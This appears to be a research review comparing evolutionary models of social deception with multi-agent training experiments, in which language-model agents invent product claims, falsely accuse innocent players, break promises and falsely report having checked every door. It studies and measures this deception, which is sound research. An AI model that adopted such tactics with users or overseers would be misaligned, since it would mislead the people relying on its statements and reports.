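All the animals start with no ability to learn and no room in their brains for strategies, and at first almost nothing changes. Each trait is useless without the other, so a mutation in one alone only makes survival less likely. Usually after 5,000 to 25,000 generations, both traits appear together and a male learns something from another. The number of strategies and the size of brains then rise quickly, in what Gavrilets and Vose call a *cognitive explosion*. Brains reach a substantial size within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations and then stop growing.

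The growth depends on how much a male gains by winning. When the most successful male could have 20 mates, average capacity reached 57.0 out of a possible 64. With a limit of 10 mates it reached 54.5, and with 5 it reached 47.5.

Gavrilets and Vose attribute the end of the explosion to the harm that large brains do to survival. That explains why learning ability stopped at about a third of its maximum. But capacity came close to the limit the modellers had set, so that limit also played a part, much as a fixed network size does in agent training.

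A large brain also reduces survival only a little compared with how much winning contests increases mating. With capacity at 54.5 out of 64 and learning ability at 0.33, the formula gives a 90% chance of survival. If a male who wins half his contests has one mate, the mating formula gives 1.8 mates to a male who wins 60%. A brain of this size is therefore worth having if it raises a male's share of wins from 50% to about 53%, even though his sisters have the same brain and don't compete. If real brains reduced survival more, or contests had less effect on mating, growth would stop sooner.

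In the model, males compete by collecting strategies. A strategy gives no advantage when both contestants know it, but males can't learn to detect or counter a rival's tricks. Strategies even became simpler over time, because simple ones spread faster from male to male. A strategy might represent deception, but the model doesn't distinguish deception from making friends. It therefore supports the claim that social competition can enlarge brains, but provides no evidence on whether deception was the cause.

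### Charging for computation

In both models, an individual is penalized for the size of its brain, whether or not it uses that brain. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) instead made every step of computing use energy. The experiment started with 16,384 random programs of 32 bytes each. In every round, a program received 24 units of energy and met another program, and each instruction it ran used one unit. To reproduce, it had to overwrite the other program's code with its own. It could also take energy from the other program, but a fifth of that energy was lost. Programs with less energy ran more slowly.

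Self-replicating programs evolved and stealing stayed rare, but the researchers' other tests don't support the conclusion that making computation use more energy suppresses exploitation. When they varied the share of stolen energy that reached the thief from 25% to 95%, thieves made up about a fifth of the population at both extremes. In a simplified model where mutual theft drained energy, thieves took over if reproduction depended on the energy left after an encounter, but lost to cooperators if it depended on the energy held beforehand.

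Jha and colleagues studied theft, not deception, and each program could read all of its partner's code, which leaves little room for lying. But their result is a reason not to assume that penalizing computation would make agents honest. The effect may depend on how success turns into offspring, and most trained agents have no offspring.

### What breeding adds

Gradient updates change a network in a direction determined by its own experience, whereas breeding keeps some members of a varied population.

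Individuals with separate genomes can inherit different tendencies to lie, so a minority of liars can persist in a population for many generations. When one network plays every agent, with no label to identify each agent, a lie that earns reward spreads to all the copies.

Breeding also makes success relative. A male in Gavrilets and Vose's model wins more contests if he makes a rival less effective. An agent trained on its own reward gains nothing from a rival's loss unless the rules of the game connect the two. Trained agents should therefore be less inclined to harm others by deceit, especially in small groups, where removing one rival makes more difference.

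Animals that reproduce sexually also compete for mates, and primates often deceive one another over mating, for example by mating out of a dominant male's sight. Almost no artificial agents have any reason to do this. One of the nearest exceptions is *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), in which simulated cells carry networks shaped by evolution, learning or both. When a cell has enough energy to reproduce, a rule searches the neighbouring cells for a genetically similar mate, and if the only neighbours have a different type of network, the cell reproduces alone. Because the search is automatic, a cell seems to gain nothing by courting or by hiding a rival's mate. Agent training therefore lacks this category of deception, which reduces the total amount of deception and makes the rest less like a monkey's.

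Finally, selection removes gullible animals only if being fooled affects their survival or number of offspring, whereas training corrects a gullible agent for every small loss of reward. Agents should therefore be harder to fool than animals about minor things, such as a few pieces of fruit.

### Robots that half stopped signalling

Inherited variation can leave a surprising mixture of behaviour. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) returned to the robots with the blue lights to find out why they didn't simply turn off their lights at the food. The robots in this study were unrelated and selected individually.

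Blue light was the best guide to the food in generation 16. Selection against attracting competitors then made robots darker near the food, and by generation 52 they were less likely to light up there than anywhere else.

The decline in lighting up near the food then stalled. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up there, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues explain that once blue light carried little information, robots became less attracted to it. A robot that lit up at the food then drew fewer competitors, so it lost little, and mutations that switched lights back on survived. In 11 of the 20 populations, selection against lighting up was significantly stronger when robots were more attracted to the light.

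The listeners varied too. About a third of the robots moved away from blue light, and another third were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot.

These robots were mostly concealing food, but some still lit up at it, which gave others a reason to keep following the light. A robot that lit up elsewhere could take advantage of these followers by deceiving them.

### Would gradient learners settle the same way?

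The incentive would weaken in the same way for gradient learners. If nobody follows the light, an agent loses no reward by lighting up, so training doesn't push it to stop. The update also shrinks as the behaviour becomes rare. It is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) for an agent that lights up with probability *p*, which makes it about 25 times smaller at 1% than at 50%. Agents would probably still light up sometimes whenever the researchers stopped training.

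Mutation, however, keeps pushing some robots back towards lighting up, and an ordinary policy gradient has no such steady push. Many training methods supply one in the form of an *entropy bonus*, a small extra reward for acting unpredictably, which keeps agents exploring. Suppose lighting up at the food loses an agent Δ points compared with staying dark, and the bonus has weight η. The agent then does best by lighting up with probability

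p = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ/η))

With η = 0.01, an agent that would lose 0.03 points by lighting up at the food does so about 5% of the time. Once the others stop following the light and the loss falls to 0.01, the best rate rises to 27%, and at a loss of 0.002 it is 45%. But lighting up more often at the food makes the light more informative, which increases the loss again. The learners should settle where these two effects balance, as the robots did.

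Trained agents would probably reach the same average rate of lighting up with much less variety. The formula gives every agent in the same position the same best rate, and agents that share an unlabelled network necessarily have the same rate. If the average were 12%, each agent might light up 12% of the time, whereas most of the robots never light up and a few do so constantly. A listener that can recognize individuals could learn to trust those few robots, but identical agents would have no such differences for it to learn.

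In one experiment, Mitri and colleagues made mutation and the mixing of parents' genes a hundred times rarer halfway through evolution. This brings selection closer to training with little randomness. Robots then lit up near the food a third less often, but the light was just as informative and attracted others just as strongly. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots foraged better, so more of them gathered at the food. By analogy, gradient learners without an entropy bonus might signal less than the robots and still reveal where the food is. This is a guess from one experiment that did not use gradient training.

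### Populations that grow and shrink

Some training methods, like breeding, involve inheritance and a kind of differential survival. In *population-based training*, researchers train many networks at once and occasionally overwrite a poor one with a copy of a better one, slightly changing the copy's training settings, such as the size of its updates. Weights can be copied directly only between networks of the same shape, so the usual version of this method can't make a successful network larger.

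Keeping many networks also gives agents varied opponents. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite work on StarCraft II in which agents trained against several pools of opponents held up against a wide range of strategies and rivalled champion players. In such a population, a trick that fools only one kind of opponent would be less useful, and agents would be harder to fool than those trained only against themselves.

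In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2019) distributed 960 agents among many copies of a game, called islands. The agents belonged to one or more *species*, and all members of a species shared one network. If members of a species earned more on one island, more of them played there in later episodes, so success also changed how many agents were on each island.

In one of their games, agents start out as young clams that can settle anywhere. Settling at once is safe, but rich feeding grounds lie further away. Agents trained alone settled at once and never reliably found them, even with an extra reward for curiosity. On crowded islands, clams that settled too close together earned nothing, so agents spread out and found the feeding grounds. Agents trained in fixed groups of 32 found them too, but less consistently, and later went back to settling at once.

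Crowding might encourage deception in the same way, since the robots had a reason to hide food only because there was too little room around it. If success attracts more competitors, a place that had enough for everyone soon has too little, and honest agents may start to gain from concealment. Leibo and colleagues did not study signals, so this is only a prediction.

The method is still very different from breeding. The total number of agents never changes, so a species can grow on one island only by shrinking on others, which Leibo and colleagues compare to migration. Members of a species are identical because training averages their experience into one network. No agent inherits a mutation, and the size of the network is fixed.

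Later papers add reproduction or propose adding it. *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (2024) lets learning agents reproduce, with selection acting on how much they explore. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) removes episodes and generations. Its agents produce mutated offspring when they have enough energy, and die when they starve or grow old. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* proposes learning agents that can reproduce at any time, and suggests that genes might also set their health or strength in combat. It does not suggest that genes set the size of the network, though they could.

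*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these worlds. More than 60,000 agents, each with its own network, look for food and water, attack one another, reproduce and die, without any reward. Predation and foraging by sight both evolved. Each agent also inherits, with mutations, a colour that others can see, so a predator could in principle evolve to look like a harmless neighbour.

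Every network in the simulation by Bejjani and colleagues has the same fixed design, with no memory and 10,000 to 25,000 weights, depending on the agent's senses. The team left memory out to keep the networks small and the simulation simple. An agent that has just escaped an attack therefore can't remember which neighbour attacked it, and no mutation can give its descendants that ability.

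## What changes when the agents start out as language models?

Most of the agents described so far began with random weights, so training or evolution had to produce whatever tricks they used. Language models already know how to lie before researchers put them into a game together, because their developers first train them to continue passages of human writing. A network can't predict novels, court transcripts and negotiations well without learning a lot about how people bluff, flatter and make excuses.

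If agents that start out as language models lie to each other, we can't conclude that rivalry taught them to. Rivalry could at most explain a change in how often or how well they lie, and researchers can detect a change only if they measure lying before the models compete. The experiments that did so in 2025 and 2026 had mixed results. Competing for an audience led one model to invent many more figures in its social media posts and another to invent fewer. Training on hidden-role games led a model to accuse innocent players more often but state fewer outright falsehoods.

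### How much do language models lie before they compete?

In *Evolving Deception*, agents bid for a contract by describing what they can do, and a client that can't see their true abilities picks the winner. When the instructions didn't mention deception, the six models tested made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions, before they had any chance to adapt. That rate had little room to rise, so the researchers also counted false claims, which averaged 3.0 to 3.6 per session. Each agent then reviewed a past session and rewrote its own instructions, while its weights stayed the same. In the version that permitted deception, one model went from winning 12% of its bids to winning 56%, and also made more false claims.

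Language models also break promises without any training to do so. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), groups of three to five agents publicly announced what they would do before choosing their actions. Leading models readily broke their word when it benefited them.

A false statement from a language model may be a mistake rather than a lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) therefore checks that a model knows what a customer is owed before counting a denial as a lie. The check is needed because language models state falsehoods even when these harm their own side. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four copies of one model, which shared a single reward, to search a maze of rooms for an exit. When an agent reported that a branch was empty after seeing at most half of it, the exit was in that branch 13% of the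 time. In 65% of these false reports, the agent claimed to have checked every door.

The false reports hurt the agents that sent them. Teams in which an agent read a false report about the exit's branch succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams. Byrne and Whiten's definition requires an advantage to the deceiver, so these reports don't count as tactical deception, although an observer who checked only whether messages were true would count them all. With training, the share of teams in which an agent read a false report of an empty branch fell only from 12.0% to 10.0%, a drop not much larger than its standard error.

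### Competing for customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured rates of deception before and after training in three simulated markets. A model wrote a sales pitch from a product description, a campaign speech from a candidate's biography, or a social media post from a news article. El and Zou instructed it to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source. It wrote two messages for each source, and 20 people simulated by another language model each chose the one they preferred.

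El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen (from Alibaba) and Llama (from Meta), in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, they trained the model to reproduce whichever of two messages most of the audience preferred, and discarded the other. In *text feedback*, they also trained it to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. They then tested the models on 1,024 new sources in each market.

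Another language model judged whether each message was deceptive. It checked sales messages for unfair or deceptive practices, and speeches and posts for figures that did not appear in the source. People agreed with its judgement in 18 of 20 sample cases for each test.

| Share of messages judged deceptive | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales pitches, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
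| Sales pitches, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Campaign speeches, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Campaign speeches, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media posts, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media posts, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Ten of the twelve trained rates are higher than the starting rate, but most of the increases are small. Qwen's rate for sales pitches rises from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15, which El and Zou report as a 57% increase. If we treat the messages before and after training as separate samples, that difference is about 1.1 standard errors. The increases in campaign speeches are between 1.2 and 1.4 standard errors. Qwen's increase in invented figures on social media is three to four standard errors, the only increase too large to attribute to chance. Llama's decrease under text feedback is about two standard errors, so it deserves nearly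 as much attention.

These calculations account only for chance variation in which sources were in the test. El and Zou averaged three rounds of judging, which reduces noise in the judge's decisions, but a second training run might have produced a different model.

They repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by short biographies. Misleading sales pitches still became 18% more common on average. Invented figures in campaign speeches didn't rise on average, even though the trained models beat the untrained ones by a wider margin than with the first audience. Qwen with text feedback invented 77% more figures on social media, while the other three trained models invented 3% to 25% fewer. The models could evidently become more persuasive without becoming less truthful.

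If rivalry explains a deceptive message, the message should also help to win the audience. Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented the product more often after training but were hardly more successful, beating the untrained version's pitches in 50.1% to 50.5% of comparisons. In one of El and Zou's social media examples, a post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. That change seems unlikely to attract more readers, so it may be a mistake that training made more common.

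El and Zou didn't train a control group on randomly chosen messages, so we can't separate the effect of the audience's choices from the effect of further training. This matters because *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that dishonesty can increase even when a model has no rivals. Training data with as little as 1% examples of bad behavior was enough to make a model behave dishonestly.

The competition is also much simpler than in a troop of monkeys. The same model writes both messages, each without knowledge of the other, so the audience is the only party that could be deceived. The set-up resembles the young monkey's false scream to his mother, except that she can start to ignore him, whereas El and Zou's audience never learns.

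### Accusing the innocent

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained a small Qwen model on three hidden-role games, which have real opponents. One was Werewolves, a version of Mafia. In Undercover, two players get a secret word slightly different from everyone else's and have to blend in. In Insider, one player secretly knows the word the others are trying to guess.

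The model first learned to imitate the turns of stronger models in games they had won. Then it played games itself, with a reward that depended only on whether its team won. The model held one seat, frozen copies of the imitation-trained model held its teammates' seats, and Gemma, a stronger model from Google, played the other team. The researchers tested four versions of the model on the same 720 games, half of them of kinds the model had not trained on. A language model labelled the speeches without being told which version it was judging.

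| Hidden players' behaviour | Untrained | After imitation | 180 updates of play | 240 updates of play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speeches accusing a player they know is innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| Speeches stating something they know is false | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| White lies, such as feigned agreement | 7% | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| Wins against Gemma | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% | 63.9% |
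| Wins against a model not met in training | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 35.6% |

The version with 180 updates made false accusations in 34% of its speeches. Of those 34 percentage points, 17 were present before any training, imitation added 5, and playing to win added 12. Someone who tested only that version would not know the starting rate and might credit all the false accusations to competition.

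That last increase is good evidence that competition can strengthen a form of deception that a model already uses. But known falsehoods fell at the same time, and He and colleagues conclude that training changed how the agents deceived rather than how much. The data don't quite establish this, because the figures for known falsehoods leave out Undercover, where hidden players pretend that their word is the same as everybody else's. After 180 updates, half of their speeches in that game copied the other team's description.

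The new lies may not have been very useful either. Between 180 and 240 updates, false accusations became more common and hidden players won less often. The gains hidden players had made playing Gemma disappeared against an unfamiliar opponent. The majority side, which has to find the hidden players, kept its gains, and its win rate against that opponent rose from 40.8% after imitation to 57.2% after 180 updates. Working together and spotting enemies seem to have been more general skills than deceiving. On a wider set of social games, the trained models improved at hidden-role games but not significantly at bluffing. They improved at bargaining at two of the three sizes tested.

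Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, also found little benefit from deception in 1,100 games of Among Us, in which players look for impostors among their crew. Impostors mostly gave vague or evasive answers rather than outright lies. They were evasive more often under social pressure, but this rarely helped them win. The models were not being trained, so the study is another measurement of how language models behave before multi-agent training.

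### Does winning teach a model to mislead?

He and colleagues trained their model to imitate winners before it played for reward. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, found that models often learned very little from a reward for winning alone. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to about 0.88, then fell to about 0.38. Secret Hitler, where votes and policies leave more evidence of who is on which side, showed a clearer gain. Results in the other games were unstable or flat.

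They then trained a model to play one fixed role at a time in Avalon, a game in which a hidden evil team tries to sabotage missions. Only the Assassin, who can win at the end by identifying a good player called Merlin, improved steadily. It learned to say very little during the game and save its effort for the final guess. The Minion, another evil player, has to conceal its loyalty and influence votes for the whole game, and its results stayed noisy. So the model learned the Assassin's simple detection task but didn't reliably learn the Minion's role, which depends more on deceiving others.

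The models did learn to mislead when Zhang and colleagues rewarded them for it directly. In One Night Werewolf, a Minion who knows the werewolf's identity earned a reward when the other players voted for an innocent player of its choice. Votes for that player increased with all five models, by 2.1% to 28.7% between the first and last 20 steps of training. In four repeated runs with one model, the increase ranged from 7.0% to 26.3%.

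As in Rescue the General, agents learned little deception when rewarded for winning and more when rewarded for misleading others. The main difficulty is probably working out from a single win or loss which of many speeches helped. Discovering that false accusations are possible can't be the whole difficulty, because a language model can make them from the start.

In both He and Zhang's experiments with deception, the players being deceived were frozen, so they could not learn. Gemma never learned to distrust the accusations that beat it, and neither did the villagers whose votes the Minion steered. Primates on both sides of a deception can learn, which should make a trick less effective the more often they meet it. Freezing the victims therefore makes deception more effective and removes the arms race at the centre of the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis.

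Self-play would restore it. He and colleagues let one model control both teams, with a separate reward for each team. Its win rate on the training games rose from 56.7% to 68.6% within 40 updates, about as fast as in the main run. But near the 90th update it began producing text until it hit the length limit, and restarting the run didn't fix this. They analyzed lies only in the main run, so we don't know whether lying and detection rose together before the collapse.

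### Copies that fall silent

In all these games the designers set one side against another. Jha and colleagues' swarms show what happens when the agents are copies of one model and have separate rewards but are not set against each other. In their second task, each of four agents received a private number between 1 and 99, and the team had to produce a sorted list of all four numbers. The agents could message one another at any time. In one version, all four earned a reward if any agent submitted the correct list. In the other, an agent earned a reward only if its own list was correct.

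The swarms succeeded on 93% of new problems with the team reward and 13% with individual rewards. Agents sharing a reward learned to broadcast their number once, near the start. Agents with individual rewards increasingly waited to read the others' numbers first, and many never sent their own. We would expect this from identical networks that each learn only from their own reward. Agents that never sent a message were correct 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent messages, even though their silence made the team less likely to succeed.

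The agents did not learn to lie. At the start of training, 1.6% of messages misstated the sender's own number. Late in training, 1.7% did with individual rewards and 1.2% with a team reward. Most of these were probably mistakes, because 25% of the misstated numbers were "forty-two", the number in the example message in the agents' instructions. No other number accounted for more than 4%.

Opposed incentives clearly did not increase false statements here, but the agents had little to gain by lying. An agent that sends a false number spoils its teammates' lists without improving its own. Staying silent also withholds the information, and could save some effort. Like the robots that switched off their lights at the food, these agents concealed information without misleading anybody.

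Even the concealment may not have been a strategy in any strong sense. Jha and colleagues read the reasoning that the silent agents wrote before acting. The agents planned to send their number in 47% of turns and mentioned reward or credit in only 1%. They had often been interrupted. Late in training, 54% of agents that received a message notification during their first turn never sent their number, compared with 16% of the rest. Training with individual rewards apparently did little to correct distracted agents, since forgetting to help others did not reduce their own reward.

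A small change to this task, rewarding only the first agent to submit a correct list, would give agents a reason to lie, because a false number could delay or eliminate a competitor. The starting rate of 1.6% is low and most of it seems to be error, so even a modest increase in lying would be easy to see. Researchers could compare the changed task with the existing version, in which agents have individual rewards but no reason to want their companions to fail.

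### Memory and the chance of being caught

The three experiments with measured starting rates differ in several of the ways that earlier sections discussed.

| | Are the agents copies? | Reward | Can those deceived check? | What happened to deception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| El and Zou | Yes, one model writes both messages | Goes to the preferred message | No | More in most cases, less in some |
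| He and colleagues, main run | Teammates nearly, opponents no | Shared by the team | Partly, from votes and deaths | More false accusations, fewer false facts |
| Jha and colleagues, private numbers | Yes | Individual or shared | No | No increase |

Agents don't remember one another from game to game in any of these studies. Jha and colleagues gave every agent a new random name for each problem and shuffled the order in which it saw its teammates, so that no agent could learn habits tied to a particular companion. Agents therefore could not benefit from deception that protects a long-term reputation. The agents in *Evolving Deception* carry lessons between sessions through their rewritten instructions, but the client judges a bid only by what the bidders say, so a bidder that overstates its abilities loses no later contracts for it.

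Unlike a monkey, a language model can reread earlier speeches in a game word for word. This may explain why He and colleagues' hidden players stopped stating false facts. In Werewolves, a player can refute a false claim about yesterday's vote by checking the record, but nothing in the record refutes "I find Robert suspicious." In the terms of McNally and Jackson's model, the record makes a false fact more likely to be detected but leaves a false accusation about as safe as before.

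The shift also appeared outside the games. He and colleagues gave their model 290 conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zipper on a product it is selling. The model stated a falsehood in 62.1% of conversations before training, 46.6% after imitation, and 30.8% after 240 updates of play. During play, evasive answers rose from 27.2% to 45.3%, while truthful answers did not change significantly (26.2% after imitation and 23.9% after play).

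El and Zou's customers saw only the two pitches, so they couldn't check the claims. One trained model said a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description didn't mention, and a customer had no reason to doubt it. El and Zou also tested one model's pitches on people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, but these people couldn't check the claims either. El and Zou point out that real buyers know more and could punish sellers for making things up.

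Together, these experiments suggest that the chance of being caught affects which lies a model learns, but they differ in too many other ways to prove it. El and Zou's method could test the idea by varying the share of customers who receive the original product description as well as the pitches, for example none, a tenth or half. If invented details became rarer as more customers could check, or vague praise like "high-quality materials" became more common, that would be direct evidence.

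### Is this a test of the hypothesis at all?

One view is that we can learn almost nothing about the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis from language models, because their training text already contains the answer. That text includes ordinary lies and a great deal of writing about how to win at Werewolf. Piche and colleagues disguised the prisoner's dilemma because people have written so much about that game too. The text was also written by primates, so if social competition did shape human minds, everything people have written about deceit is partly its product. A model that learns deceit from the text therefore starts with the result the experiment was meant to explain.

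The starting rate is hard to interpret too. After language models learn to continue text, developers usually train them to be helpful and honest, a stage with no equivalent in monkeys. If lying increases under competition, the model may have become a better liar, or further training may only have weakened its reluctance to lie.

The opposing view is that primates did not start from nothing either. The hypothesis concerns what competition did to ancestors that already had some social skill, and researchers can similarly study what competition does to an ability a language model already has. The model's signals are also easier to interpret than the private conventions of agents trained from scratch, because English words have a meaning before the first game. An observer can therefore usually tell whether a claim is false.

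The second view is more convincing as long as the question stays narrow. We can use these experiments to test whether competition makes an agent lie more often, more successfully or differently, but not to learn how lying began or whether competition enlarges brains. One of these changes in lying can happen without the others. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, training that rewarded deception made models' lies succeed more often in conversations where they had no incentive to lie, but did not make them lie more often when they had one. Training for honesty reduced deception.

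The research mostly lacks a comparison between equal amounts of training with and without rivals. The untrained model and imitation stage in He and colleagues' study come closest, because they show how much the model deceived before it played to win. A better control would train the same model for the same number of updates on a game with the same talking and voting but no opposing side, then compare false accusations in the two versions. If they rose from 22% to 34% only in the version with opponents, competition would be the likely cause. If they rose in both, the increase would have come from training a language model to win games, with or without opponents.
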